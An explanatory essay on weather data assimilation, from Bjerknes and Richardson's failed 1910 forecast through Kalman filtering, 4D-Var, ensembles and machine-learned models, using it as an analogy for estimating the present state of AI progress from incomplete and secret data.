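# Data assimilation in weather forecasting and the problem of knowing the present state of AI

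## Why a forecast needs an estimate of the present

Weather services use data assimilation to estimate what the atmosphere is doing now. They take a short forecast from a few hours earlier, correct it with new measurements from balloons, aircraft, ground stations and satellites, and start the next forecast from the corrected result. They need this step because a weather model, a computer program that applies the laws of physics, calculates only how the air changes from one moment to the next, so it must be given starting values. These values make up the state, the set of quantities that describe a system at one moment. In *Numerical Weather Prediction*, the meteorologist Peter Lynch counts about 1.2 billion numbers in the state of the global model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was running when he wrote.

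People also forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will manage a given job, how fast they will improve, and how they will affect employment or security. Such a forecast has a starting point, even if the forecaster doesn't write it down. That starting point is harder to establish than it looks, because companies keep some of their best systems to themselves for a while and several of the quantities that matter most have no public record. Meteorologists have worked for more than a century on how to estimate a present state that nobody can observe in full.

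### Bjerknes's two conditions

In January 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes published a paper on weather prediction that Gramelsberger (2009), in *Conceiving Meteorology as the exact science of the atmosphere*, treats as a milestone. Bjerknes argued that if later weather develops from earlier weather according to physical law, two things are necessary and sufficient to predict it. The first is "a sufficiently accurate knowledge of the state of the atmosphere at the initial time", in the translation quoted by Lynch (2004) in *Richardson's Forecast*, and the second is a sufficiently accurate knowledge of the laws by which one state develops from another. He called the corresponding steps diagnostic and prognostic, respectively, terms he borrowed from medicine.

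The physical laws were mostly known. Bjerknes named seven variables (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind) and seven equations for them, though he mistakenly listed the second law of thermodynamics where he needed an equation for the conservation of water. The present state of the atmosphere was less well known, because there were few observations over the seas and almost none of the upper air. Bjerknes hoped that a complete diagnosis of that state would soon be available, daily or at least on designated days, but Pu and Kalnay (2018), who match his plan to the parts of a modern forecasting system, date the global observing system to the 1970s.

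### Richardson's forecast

Bjerknes meant to work with charts, but Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who had read him, preferred arithmetic. He divided the map into cells and the air into five layers, tabulated the pressure, wind, temperature and moisture, and replaced the equations with rules for stepping the table forward in time. To show the method at work on a real case, he chose central Europe at 7 a.m. Greenwich time on 20 May 1910 because, as he explained in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), the observations for that hour were the most complete he knew of. Since that day was long past, he could compare his forecast with what had happened.

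The work took Richardson about two years, much of it in France, where he drove an ambulance during the First World War. According to Lynch's chapter *Richardson's forecast*, the result was twenty numbers. The one people remember is a predicted rise in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours at a point about 65 km north-west of Munich. Ordinary pressure at sea level is a little over 1,000 hPa, and a normal weather system changes it by about 2 hPa in six hours. Richardson reported that the barometer had been "nearly steady".

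Arithmetic mistakes did not cause the error. Lynch found some in Richardson's hand calculation, but none that mattered, and his computer program, which follows Richardson's method on Richardson's data, gave 145.4 hPa. A reviewer of Lynch's book in American Scientist also rules out a popular explanation, numerical instability, in which errors grow from step to step because the time steps are too long. The reviewer points out that Richardson's step was too long, but he took only one, so the errors had no chance to grow.

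Richardson blamed the error in his forecast on the winds in his starting table. Too few balloon stations measured them, and those stations were unevenly spaced. He complained in his preface that weather stations in general lay on the map "as if they had fallen from a pepperpot", because people had put them next to old observatories, aerodromes or an enthusiast's house.

An example from Lynch's 2004 talk shows how small errors in the winds can ruin a calculation of pressure change. The pressure at the ground is roughly the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into the column than out of it. If a west wind blows across a square column 15 km wide, and air enters the western side 1 metre per second faster than it leaves the eastern side, the column gains one part in 15,000 of its air each second, which raises the pressure by about 7 pascals. At that rate the pressure would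 double in roughly four hours. In the real atmosphere, inflow and outflow nearly cancel, both between sides of a column and between low and high levels, and the remaining change is about a hundredth the size of the separate terms. Computing it by subtracting large, slightly wrong numbers therefore gives mostly error. Max Margules made this point in 1904, the same year as Bjerknes's paper, and concluded that nobody could measure winds precisely enough to calculate pressure change this way. Richardson seems not to have known of Margules's work.

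Lynch accepts that the winds were bad, but he finds a deeper fault in the mismatch between Richardson's winds and pressures. Outside the tropics, the push on large-scale moving air from high pressure towards low and the sideways deflection from the Earth's rotation nearly cancel. Winds and pressures therefore fit one another closely, a condition that meteorologists call balance. In Richardson's data the two forces hardly offset each other, and in the top two layers their east–west parts pointed the same way. Air converged on the column in all five layers at once. Lynch argues that even if Richardson had adjusted the winds to remove all the convergence, large false changes would soon have returned, because the pressures would still not have fitted the winds.

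Equations that start from such values produce gravity waves, fast oscillations that have little to do with the coming weather. Richardson had calculated the slope of a wave and extended it for six hours. In a chapter that shares its title with Richardson's book, *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, Lynch compares this to seeing a wave raise the water on a beach by a metre in a second and concluding that the tide will rise by more than 21 km in the next six hours. Taking a great many short steps would have given Richardson a noisy forecast around a reasonable average, but nobody could do that by hand.

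Lynch then repaired the starting data. He passed them through a filter that removes the fast oscillations, left the forecasting method alone, and ran it again. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, gives the results side by side, as predicted pressure changes over six hours in hPa:

| Height | Richardson, by hand | Lynch's program, same data | Lynch's program, balanced data |
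|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 km | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| 7.2 km | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
| 4.2 km | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 2.0 km | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| Surface | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |

A fall of 0.9 hPa is typical of a nearly steady barometer. The adjustments that achieve this can be small, so a table of present conditions can look sensible entry by entry and still be useless because the entries contradict one another.

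Comparing this episode with an earlier forecast also shows that the accuracy required by "sufficiently" in Bjerknes's conditions depends on how the forecaster will use the data. In 1908 Felix Exner, working in Vienna, made a forecast with a method that was much less demanding of data. He assumed that wind and pressure were in balance, calculated an average westerly wind from temperatures, and moved the pressure pattern along with it, with a correction for heating. His map agreed fairly well with observations for four hours of the evening of 3 January 1895. Exner himself stressed how limited the method was. Still, his data were accurate enough for it, whereas Richardson's calculation needed more accurate data than the best available.

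Richardson's observations also took too long to collect for a real forecast, though this did not matter in a test on an old date. Balloons carried the instruments up, and somebody had to find them after they came down and read the recordings. Lynch, in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, says this took days or even weeks.

### What a table for AI would contain

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, a long computation that adjusts the program's internal numbers using many examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time, whether or not its developer, the company that trained it, has released it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before release or without one. For example, the model can write code or run experiments for the staff. Release lag is the time between a capability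 existing inside a developer and the public being able to see it. If a model finishes training in January, the company's engineers start using it in February, and customers get it in June, the release lag is five months. Anyone who judges AI in May by the models on sale is judging an older frontier.

This resembles the wait for Richardson's balloons, but it is a worse problem because the delay may depend on what is being measured. The time it took to find a balloon had nothing to do with the temperatures it had recorded. A developer, however, chooses when to release a model and may hold back the most capable models longest, because they are valuable or dangerous. The missing observations are then a biased sample.

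A table of the present state of AI, like the one Richardson filled in for that morning in 1910, would probably need at least four entries. The first is the ability of the best existing model, which may be unreleased. Researchers estimate ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that they give to many models for comparison. The second is the computing power in use, meaning how many calculations per second the developers' chips perform and how much of that goes to training new models, running experiments and serving customers. The third is algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability as methods improve. If training a model to a certain score took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in one year and 10²⁴ two years later, methods improved tenfold in that time. The fourth is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research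 goes with AI tools than without them.

The entries depend on one another, as wind and pressure do. Suppose a forecaster judges that the past year's gain in ability was worth a twelvefold increase in training computation. She believes that actual computation grew fourfold, so she attributes the remaining factor of three to better methods. If computation in fact grew sixfold, better methods account for only a factor of two, and her error about computation has caused an error in her entry for methods. This is a milder version of Richardson's difficulty with inflow and outflow, because a quantity calculated as a remainder includes the errors in the quantities used to calculate it.

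A forecaster who extends a line through past benchmark scores needs only the table's ability entry, and is in roughly Exner's position. Forecasting whether AI will speed up its own development requires all four entries, and they must be consistent with one another.

A forecast needs an accurate starting point even without laws of motion, which nobody has for AI progress. AI forecasters mostly extend trends, or build small models of how money, chips and research feed one another. The weather forecasters whom Richardson hoped to supersede had no usable equations either. The Meteorological Office in London kept an index of old weather maps, and staff looked up the ones most like the current map and assumed that the weather would develop the same way again. They could forecast about three days ahead at most. If the current map was wrong, they would have picked the wrong old maps to compare it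 with.

### Three reasons why an entry may be blank

Some quantities are known but kept secret. A developer knows how many chips it runs and what its unreleased model scored last week, but does not publish the figures. Outsiders can press for disclosure or infer the figures from things a company cannot easily hide.

Other quantities are unknown because nobody has measured them, as was the case with the winds between Richardson's balloon stations. Much of the research speed-up from AI tools is also unmeasured. Measuring it properly would require observing the same research done both with the tools and without them. A company can arrange that for small tasks, but for a year's research programme it can observe only what happened. Algorithmic progress is easier to measure in principle, since one can train models by old and new methods to the same score and compare the costs. But those costs are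 large, and somebody has to want the answer enough to pay them.

The remaining problem is the lack of an agreed definition. Pressure is force per unit area, so two careful people with good barometers will agree about it, but they may disagree about the research speed-up if one counts code written per week and the other counts results that held up. "The best existing model" is also ambiguous. It is unclear whether a half-trained model should count, or whether a model that does much better with more computing time per question has one ability or several. More data will not settle these questions. People have to choose a definition and keep to it long enough for the figures to be comparable.

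Sorting the gaps this way is useful because what fills one kind may not fill another. The research speed-up inside a developer has all three problems. A law that forced the company to open its records would end the secrecy, but readers would still lack the comparison that nobody ran and a rule for turning the records into a single number. Computing power is mainly secret. Its units are standard and the owner of the chips can count them, so one honest disclosure would fill most of the gap.

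## How data assimilation merges observations with a model

A short forecast gives a value for every entry in the table of present weather, including the many that nobody has measured. Meteorologists call the forecast, once corrected with observations, the analysis. *The Impact of Data Latency on Operational Global Weather Forecasting* (Casey and Cucurull, 2022) describes the analysis as the best estimate of the true state of the atmosphere at a given time from all suitable data.

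### One cycle

The global forecasting system of the US weather service repeats the same steps every six hours. For the analysis at midnight Greenwich time, it begins with a forecast that started from the 6 p.m. analysis. This forecast is called the background, or first guess. The midnight analysis uses observations from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., so the forecast runs for nine hours to cover that whole period.

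For each observation, the program calculates what the instrument would have read if the background were right, and subtracts this from the actual reading. It weights the differences according to the usual size of errors in such forecasts and instruments, and uses them to correct the background. The result is the midnight analysis. A new nine-hour forecast starts from it and serves as the background for 6 a.m.

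Casey and Cucurull ran a copy of this system on data from summer 2020, and it took in more than 6 million observations per cycle. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives a figure close to Lynch's, about a billion unknowns, in a 2025 history of its methods. Although the observation count comes from the US system, the unknowns far outnumber the observations, and many observations are clustered over the same places.

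The background fills the gaps partly because it contains the effect of older observations. A balloon over Ireland on Monday improves Monday's analysis over Ireland. By Tuesday the forecast has carried that air, and the improvement, over Denmark.

### The update for one temperature

Suppose the background gives 10 °C for a town and a thermometer there reads 13 °C. The best estimate depends on how large the errors of each tend to be. The variance of an error is the average of its square. In this example the background's error variance is 4, which means that forecasts like this one typically miss by about 2 °C, and the thermometer's error variance is 1.

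Write b for the background and B for its error variance, y for the observation and R for its error variance. The analysis a lies somewhere between b and y:

a = b + K(y − b)

K is the gain, the weight that the observation gets. With K = 0 the analysis ignores the thermometer, and with K = 1 it ignores the forecast. The error of the analysis is (1 − K) times the background's error plus K times the thermometer's error. If both errors average zero and have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the analysis error is

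A = (1 − K)²B + K²R

This is smallest where its slope with respect to K is zero, that is, where (1 − K)B = KR. Solving for K gives

K = B / (B + R), and then A = (1 − K)B

In the example, K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The analysis is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4 °C, and its error variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. That is lower than the thermometer's variance of 1, so the forecast improves the estimate slightly even though its error variance is four times the thermometer's.

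The formula for A does not use the reading of 13 °C. If the thermometer had read 30 °C, the calculated variance would still be 0.8, even though the gap between the reading and the background would make anyone suspect a broken instrument. Weather centres therefore screen observations before using them and reject those implausibly far from the background.

### Correcting a place where nobody measured

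A second town nearby has no thermometer. The background there is 7 °C, again with an error variance of 4. The forecast errors in the two towns are related, because a forecast that brings in warm air too slowly will be too cold in both. The covariance, the average of the product of the two errors, measures this relation. In this example it is 2, so when the forecast is 2 °C too cold in the first town, it is on average 1 °C too cold in the second.

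The same minimisation gives the second town a gain equal to the covariance divided by B + R, which is 2/5 = 0.4. Its estimated temperature rises by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 °C, to 8.2 °C, and the variance of that estimate falls by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, from 4 to 3.2. If the covariance were zero, the first town's thermometer reading would not change the estimate for the second town.

An observation of one quantity can also correct the forecast of another. Because of the balance between winds and pressures, errors in the forecast pressure are correlated with errors in the forecast wind, so a barometer reading can correct the forecast wind even without a wind measurement.

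To handle many places and instruments at once, let b, y and a become lists of numbers, and B and R become tables, or matrices. B contains the variance of every background error and the covariance of every pair. A further matrix, H, turns a state into the readings that the instruments should show. The formulas keep their shape:

K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹

a = b + K(y − Hb)

A = (I − KH)B

The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⁻¹ is the matrix version of division, and I is the matrix version of the number 1. For the two towns, B has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), and H is (1, 0) because the thermometer measures only the first town's temperature. BHᵀ is then (4, 2), HBHᵀ + R is 5, and K is (0.8, 0.4), as before. The new matrix A has the rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 3.2).

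With a billion unknowns, B would have 10¹⁸ entries. No computer could work with a table that large, and no one could fill it in, because nobody knows the true state well enough to observe that many pairs of errors. Assimilation methods differ mainly in how they avoid these two problems.

### What a satellite should have read

A thermometer measures an entry of the table directly, but most satellite instruments measure radiance, the strength of the radiation that reaches them at a particular wavelength. Air at many heights emits this radiation, so a single reading depends on the temperature through a thick layer and, at some wavelengths, on water vapour, clouds and the ground below.

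The observation operator, H, gives an instrument's expected reading for any given state. Suppose one satellite channel measures a weighted average of the temperatures of three layers, with weights of 0.2 for the top layer, 0.5 for the middle and 0.3 for the bottom. If the background temperatures of these layers are 220, 240 and 260 kelvin, the expected reading is 44 + 120 + 78 = 242 kelvin. The satellite reads 243 kelvin.

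A single number is not enough to tell which layer was too cold. If the background errors in the layers are unrelated and each has variance 1, and the instrument's error variance is 0.62 (chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), the formula gives gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the top layer warms by 0.2 kelvin, the middle by 0.5 and the bottom by 0.3. The middle layer's variance falls from 1 to 0.75, while the top layer's falls only to 0.96. Other channels weight the layers differently, so using several together narrows down where the error was.

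Weather centres used to convert the radiances into temperature profiles, known as retrievals, and then treat these much like balloon soundings. Many different profiles fit the same radiances, so the conversion needed outside information, often long-term averages, and errors in those averages ended up in the profiles. According to ECMWF, these retrievals had at best a neutral effect on forecasts at most centres. Once centres put the observation operator inside the analysis, the program could compare measured radiances with calculated ones, so the conversion was no longer needed.

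Much then depends on how good the operator is. Radiation from land, snow and ice is harder to calculate than radiation from open sea, and for years ECMWF discarded much of the microwave data that these surfaces affect. It began using more of that data in November 2024, after improving the calculations.

### The Kalman filter

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 a method for estimating a system that changes between measurements. It uses the update above and adds a rule for what happens to the errors during the forecast. If M is the rule by which the model carries a state forward, the next background and its error variances are

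b′ = Ma

B′ = MAMᵀ + Q

Q is the variance of the errors that the model itself adds.

The single thermometer illustrates this too. Suppose six hours of forecasting multiply any error in the starting temperature by 1.5, and the model adds errors with a variance of 1.2. The analysis had a variance of 0.8, so the next background has a variance of 1.5² × 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. The next reading gets a gain of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and after a few more cycles the gain settles near 0.74. If the thermometer fails for one cycle, the variance of 3.0 grows to 1.5² × 3.0 + 1.2 = 7.95, and the first reading after the repair gets a gain of 0.89. The longer the system has gone without a measurement, the more weight the next one should get.

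For linear systems with correctly known error variances, no other linear method gives a smaller average squared error. The atmosphere is not linear, and computing B′ exactly would mean running the model forward about once for every unknown, or about a billion times in six hours, which no centre can do.

### Variational methods

The 12.4 °C of the example can also come from a search. Define a penalty for any candidate temperature x:

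J(x) = (x − b)²/B + (y − x)²/R

The penalty increases with x's distance from the background and from the observation, and it increases faster with distance from whichever has the smaller variance. It is 9 at 10 °C, 2 at 12 °C and 2.25 at 13 °C, with a minimum of 1.8 at 12.4 °C. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 12.4 °C is also the most probable temperature.

For a full state the penalty is

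J(x) = (x − b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − b) + (y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx)

A computer can find its minimum by moving downhill step by step, without writing out K. The method still needs the matrix B, which centres represent with a compact set of rules. This is three-dimensional variational assimilation, or 3D-Var, which the US centre introduced in 1995 and ECMWF in 1996.

ECMWF's earlier method, optimal interpolation, had solved the problem region by region, which could leave jumps in the analysis where regions met. 3D-Var solved it for the whole globe at once, but it treated all the observations in a window as simultaneous and used the model only to provide the background. The resulting winds and pressures could be inconsistent with one another, the same fault that Lynch found in Richardson's data, and centres had to filter out the false oscillations this caused.

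Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, brings in time. It looks for a state at the start of the window from which the model runs close to every observation at the moment of that observation. The penalty becomes

J(x) = (x − b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − b) + Σ (yₜ − HMₜx)ᵀR⁻¹(yₜ − HMₜx)

where Mₜ carries the state from the start of the window to time t, and Σ adds up all the times. ECMWF adopted it in 1997, with a window of six hours that it later extended to twelve. Because every candidate is a run of the model, the analysis respects the model's own physics. Moving features also become informative. If satellite images show a band of moist air drifting east over several hours, only a suitable wind in the model can reproduce the drift, so the images correct the wind.

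The search has to find how to adjust a billion starting values at once to reduce the penalty. A companion program, the adjoint, works backwards through the forecast to calculate how a small change in each value would change the penalty. Doing this with the full model at every step would take too much computation, so ECMWF searches in four rounds with a simplified, coarser version and returns to the full model only between rounds.

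### Ensembles

The remaining problem is where B comes from. ECMWF at first used long-term statistics, so the assumed errors were much the same on a calm day as in a developing storm. An ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, gives an estimate for the day in question. Three forecasts for the two towns might look like this, in °C:

| Forecast | Town with thermometer | Town without |
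|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Average | 10 | 7 |

The variance of each column is 4 and the covariance is 2 (dividing by one less than the number of forecasts, as is usual for small samples). These are the values assumed in the worked example. An ensemble Kalman filter uses them in the update formula to correct each forecast, then starts the next set of forecasts from the corrected ones.

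Three forecasts are far too few in practice, because some will agree by chance. Casey and Cucurull used 20. Even with 20, unrelated errors at two places will typically show a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, and the formula would then use a temperature reading in Norway to adjust the temperature in Peru. Centres guard against this by shrinking the covariances with distance, which is called localisation.

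ECMWF combines the approaches by running several 4D-Var analyses in parallel, altering the observations and the model slightly in each, and using the spread among them to estimate the background errors for its main analysis. When tropical cyclone Aere was near the Philippines in May 2011, the spread was large to the north-east of the storm. In an experiment that used this information, readings from land stations corrected the pressure further out in that area, which helped put the storm in the right position. The parallel analyses also need more computing than any other part of ECMWF's assimilation system, and the centre hasn't settled whether a method that needs less could replace them.

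### Biased instruments and misjudged errors

The update formula assumes that errors average out to zero. Suppose the town's thermometer hangs in the sun and always reads 1 °C too high. With a gain of 0.8, the analysis will be 0.8 °C too warm on average, but the calculated variance will still be 0.8. More thermometers with the same fault make the analysis worse. Ten of them, treated as independent, have a combined error variance of 0.1, which raises the gain to 0.98. The analysis is then about 0.98 °C too warm on average, while its calculated variance falls to about 0.1, roughly an eighth of its value with one thermometer.

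Centres look for biases by averaging the difference between readings and background over many cases. The European weather satellite MetOp-C launched on 7 November 2018, and one of its instruments was producing good profiles six days later. Within days, ECMWF had compared them with its forecasts, alongside readings from the same kind of instrument on two older satellites. The model may be biased too, so an average difference alone does not show whether the readings or the model are wrong, but a second instrument with a known calibration helps to determine this.

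The other assumption is that B and R are right. If the background's true variance is 4 but the centre assumes 1, the gain is 0.5 and the analysis is 11.5 °C. The calculated variance is 0.5, but the true one is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, which is worse than the thermometer's variance of 1. Overestimating the background's error does less harm in this case. With an assumed variance of 16, the gain is 0.94 and the true variance is 0.90, close to the best possible 0.8.

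Errors in the covariance can worsen estimates for places that nobody observes. If a mountain range separates the two towns and their forecast errors are unrelated, an assumed covariance of 2 still shifts the second town's temperature estimate by 1.2 °C. The estimate's real error variance rises from 4 to 4.8, although the calculated variance falls to 3.2.

An underestimated background error can also perpetuate itself. It makes the gain too small, so observations correct the forecast too little, and the calculated variance then shrinks further. After enough cycles, observations barely affect the forecast. To prevent this, many centres multiply the ensemble's variances by a factor slightly above 1, a technique called inflation. According to *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025), forecast accuracy depends strongly on how people choose and tune the inflation.

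### Errors in the model

Standard 4D-Var treats the model as exact within the window. This assumption worked fairly well for most of the lower atmosphere, but ECMWF's model had a persistent temperature error in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. 4D-Var could reduce the mismatch with the observations only by changing the starting state, even where the model caused the mismatch.

A newer version, weak-constraint 4D-Var, also solves for the model's error and gives it its own penalty term. ECMWF credits it with reducing the stratospheric error and has since extended it to the air near the ground. The gap between a forecast and an observation can combine errors in the starting state, the model and the instrument, so the method still needs an assumption to separate them. One such assumption is that the model's error changes slowly, while errors in the starting state change with the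 weather.

### Late data

Observations take time to reach a weather centre, and the public needs its forecast before they have all arrived. The US system therefore makes two analyses for each time. The early one for midnight starts at 2:45 a.m. and is the starting point for the 16-day forecast that people use. The final one starts at 6 a.m., after all the data have come in, and the only forecast run from it is the nine-hour background for the next cycle.

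Casey and Cucurull counted the observations in one cycle of June 2020:

| Type of observation | Full set | In time for the early analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite radiances | 4,252,116 | 3,192,351 | 75% |
| Wind | 362,536 | 334,622 | 92% |
| Radio occultation | 212,685 | 173,417 | 82% |
| Temperature | 104,519 | 100,569 | 96% |
| Surface pressure | 72,122 | 68,041 | 94% |
| Moisture | 25,622 | 25,138 | 98% |

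In radio occultation, a satellite measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, which depends on temperature and moisture.

They then reran the forecasts for 15 June to 31 July 2020, after a two-week warm-up, and checked them against ECMWF's analyses. In one experiment, the long forecasts got the full set of data, as if everything had arrived on time. This helped only slightly, mostly in the first two or three days. In another, they withheld the late data from the final analyses as well, so these observations never entered the system. The error in temperature about 5.5 km up rose from 0.6 to 0.8 kelvin at the start of the forecast and remained significantly larger for nine days. The forecasts stayed worse for longer in the southern extratropics than in the northern, though the south was in winter and had stronger storms.

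The two results differ so much because each analysis starts from a background that depends on earlier observations. An observation that arrives too late for today's long forecast still improves the final analysis, and the short forecasts carry the improvement into every later cycle. If the system never receives the observation, each later background is a little worse.

Casey and Cucurull also withheld the late data one type at a time. Leaving out late radiances, a quarter of the total, made no significant difference, but leaving out the much smaller share of late balloon, aircraft, ship and surface reports did. No single type accounted for the whole loss, and when they withheld the aircraft, ship and balloon reports separately, the losses almost disappeared. Observations overlap, so other types can make up for the absence of any one. The experiments ran at reduced resolution and covered one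 summer during the pandemic, when fewer aircraft were reporting, so the figures may not apply to other seasons or systems.

In *Global Forecast Impact of Low Data Latency Infrared and Microwave Sounders Observations*, satellite data that arrived within 20 minutes improved global forecasts, but the gain from even faster delivery was not obvious. ECMWF changed its 4D-Var search, which runs in several rounds, to accept new observations while it is running, so that only the last round is time-critical. The centre names this change as the main reason for its gain in forecast skill between 2018 and 2020.

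### Machine-learned forecasts and their starting state

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten physics-based models on many measures. ECMWF put its own neural network model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS scores better than ECMWF's physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and lead times.

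AIFS replaces the forecast step but needs the same starting table. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), a team at ECMWF, state in their slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that the operational AIFS still has a "hard dependency on 4D-Var". Its training depends on 4D-Var too, because the network learned mostly from ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF made by running one version of its assimilation system over the weather since 1950. Most other leading AI weather models learned from the same archive, and the slides describe them all as about equally skilful. The team also cites an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could add one or two days of useful forecast, while better starting states could add four or five.

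Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, depends less on analyses but still needs them. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that global centres publish analyses only every six hours and some hours late, so the newest one is always between 6 and 12 hours old. A network that uses only analyses also inherits their biases, which are considerable for rain and surface temperature. WeatherNext 3 therefore adds hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth. At 2 p.m., for example, the latest analysis is from 6 a.m. The system takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 8 a.m., and six satellite images from 8 a.m. to 1 p.m. Like an assimilation cycle, it combines a short forecast with newer observations, except that training has set the weights. Rasp and colleagues find that the hourly refresh improves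 short-range forecasts, particularly of rain.

A few systems do without an analysis. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) distinguishes them from projects that use machine learning for only part of the assimilation. Aardvark Weather, for instance, estimates its starting state directly from observations. Huracan, from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, feeds observations to a trained assimilation model, which produces an ensemble of starting states for a trained forecast model. *Huracan* (2025) claims that this is the first system of its type to achieve accuracy comparable with that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using fewer observations. ObsCast, described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), takes a similar approach to regional forecasting, starting with the contiguous United States.

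ECMWF's own candidate is GraphDOP, a neural network trained on 10 to 20 years of observations without any reanalysis or physics-based model. It takes twelve hours of readings from satellites, balloons, stations and other instruments and predicts their readings for the next twelve. Boucher and colleagues match its three parts to the steps of a conventional system. The first combines the readings into an internal state, as assimilation does. The second moves that state forward in time, and the third turns it into expected readings, like an observation operator. Their stated reason for trying this is that ERA5's assimilation used less than 5% of the available observations.

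*AI-DOP*, an article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues in ECMWF's winter 2025/26 newsletter, compares GraphDOP with the physics-based model at equal resolution for June 2022 in the northern extratropics. For temperature 2 metres above the ground, GraphDOP's error began at 1.8 kelvin, compared with 2.4 for the physics-based model, and the two converged by day 4. GraphDOP's forecasts of wind near the ground were more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two models were equally accurate for about a day, after which the physics-based model was more accurate, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter. Part of GraphDOP's advantage near the ground is expected, because it was trained to predict weather station readings and the comparison uses such readings.

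A prototype version of GraphDOP now runs every day and delivers its forecast ten minutes after the cutoff for observations. The team lists problems that conventional assimilation already has ways of handling, such as instrument failures and data from new satellites. A trained network has no entries for individual observations that can be edited, whereas in the conventional formula a missing observation is dropped from y and H, and a new one is added with an operator and an error variance.

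*Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* reports that machine-learned models are generally hard to keep stable when they supply the background in a cycle with real observations. One earlier attempt succeeded only after its developers filtered out fine-scale noise, much as Lynch did with Richardson's data.

Physics-based assimilation is still developing. An ECMWF upgrade scheduled for 12 May 2026 introduced fully coupled assimilation, which corrects the atmosphere and the ocean together, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026). The centre expects 4D-Var to remain central to its physics-based forecasts, but it is testing whether observations alone can replace 4D-Var.

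## What satellites did for Southern Hemisphere forecasts

Simmons (2003), in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction*, reports that in the early 1980s a three-day forecast for the Southern Hemisphere was only a little better than a five-day forecast for the Northern Hemisphere. By 2003 the south was only a little behind at the same range. The usual explanation, that satellites supplied observations where there had been few, accounts for part of the improvement, but weather satellites first flew in the 1960s, long before the gap closed. Weather centres keep old observations, so meteorologists can estimate what made the difference by rerunning past forecasts with some data left out or with newer methods.

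### Why the south was poorly observed

Balloon stations need land or a ship, and ships and aircraft report the weather mainly along busy routes. The Southern Hemisphere has more ocean than the Northern and fewer busy routes. In 1958, weather ships at fixed positions launched balloons across the North Atlantic, but large areas of ocean elsewhere had hardly any observations.

Simmons maps how much the observations corrected the background forecast in 1958, using a modern system rerun on that year's data. The corrections were large along the west coast of North America, where the first balloon observations corrected errors that had grown over the Pacific. Over the emptiest oceans they were small because there were no observations to correct the forecast, so a small correction does not by itself show that a forecast was good. In 2001 the corrections over those oceans were larger, although forecasts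 had improved, because satellites, buoys and aircraft now reported from there.

### How centres score a forecast

Centres usually compare forecasts by the height of the 500 hPa surface, the level at which the pressure has fallen to about half its value at the ground. It lies around 5.5 km up, and its high and low areas show where the large weather systems are. The surface is always lower near the poles than near the tropics, so a forecast that reproduced this slope would look good without predicting any weather. Meteorologists therefore subtract the long-term average for the place and time of year, and call the remainder the anomaly.

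The anomaly correlation measures how well the pattern of forecast anomalies matches the pattern in the later analysis. With f for a forecast anomaly and v for the analysed one, its simplest form is

r = Σfv / √(Σf² × Σv²)

where Σ adds up all the places on the map. Suppose that the forecast anomalies at four places are +80, −40, +20 and −60 metres, and that the analysis later gives +60, −60, −20 and −20. The products add up to 8,000 and the squares to 12,000 and 8,000, so the score is 0.82. A perfect forecast scores 1, or 100%, and a forecast unrelated to the weather scores about 0. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, treat scores above 60% as useful and scores above 80% as highly accurate.

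Simmons compares the hemispheres only by anomaly correlation because anomalies differ in size between them, which would make a comparison of average errors in metres unfair. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the example is 32 metres. If every anomaly were half as large, the error would be 16 metres, but the forecast would be no more skilful and its anomaly correlation would still be 0.82.

### The record since 1980

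Southern forecasts improved faster than northern ones over the following two decades, and Bauer and colleagues date the convergence of the two curves to the years after 1999. Improvement was fastest in the late 1990s. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) reports that the error of ECMWF's one-day forecasts fell from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the south and from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the north in the four years to August 2001. Southern forecasts gained a day of range in about three years, which had taken northern forecasts about a decade.

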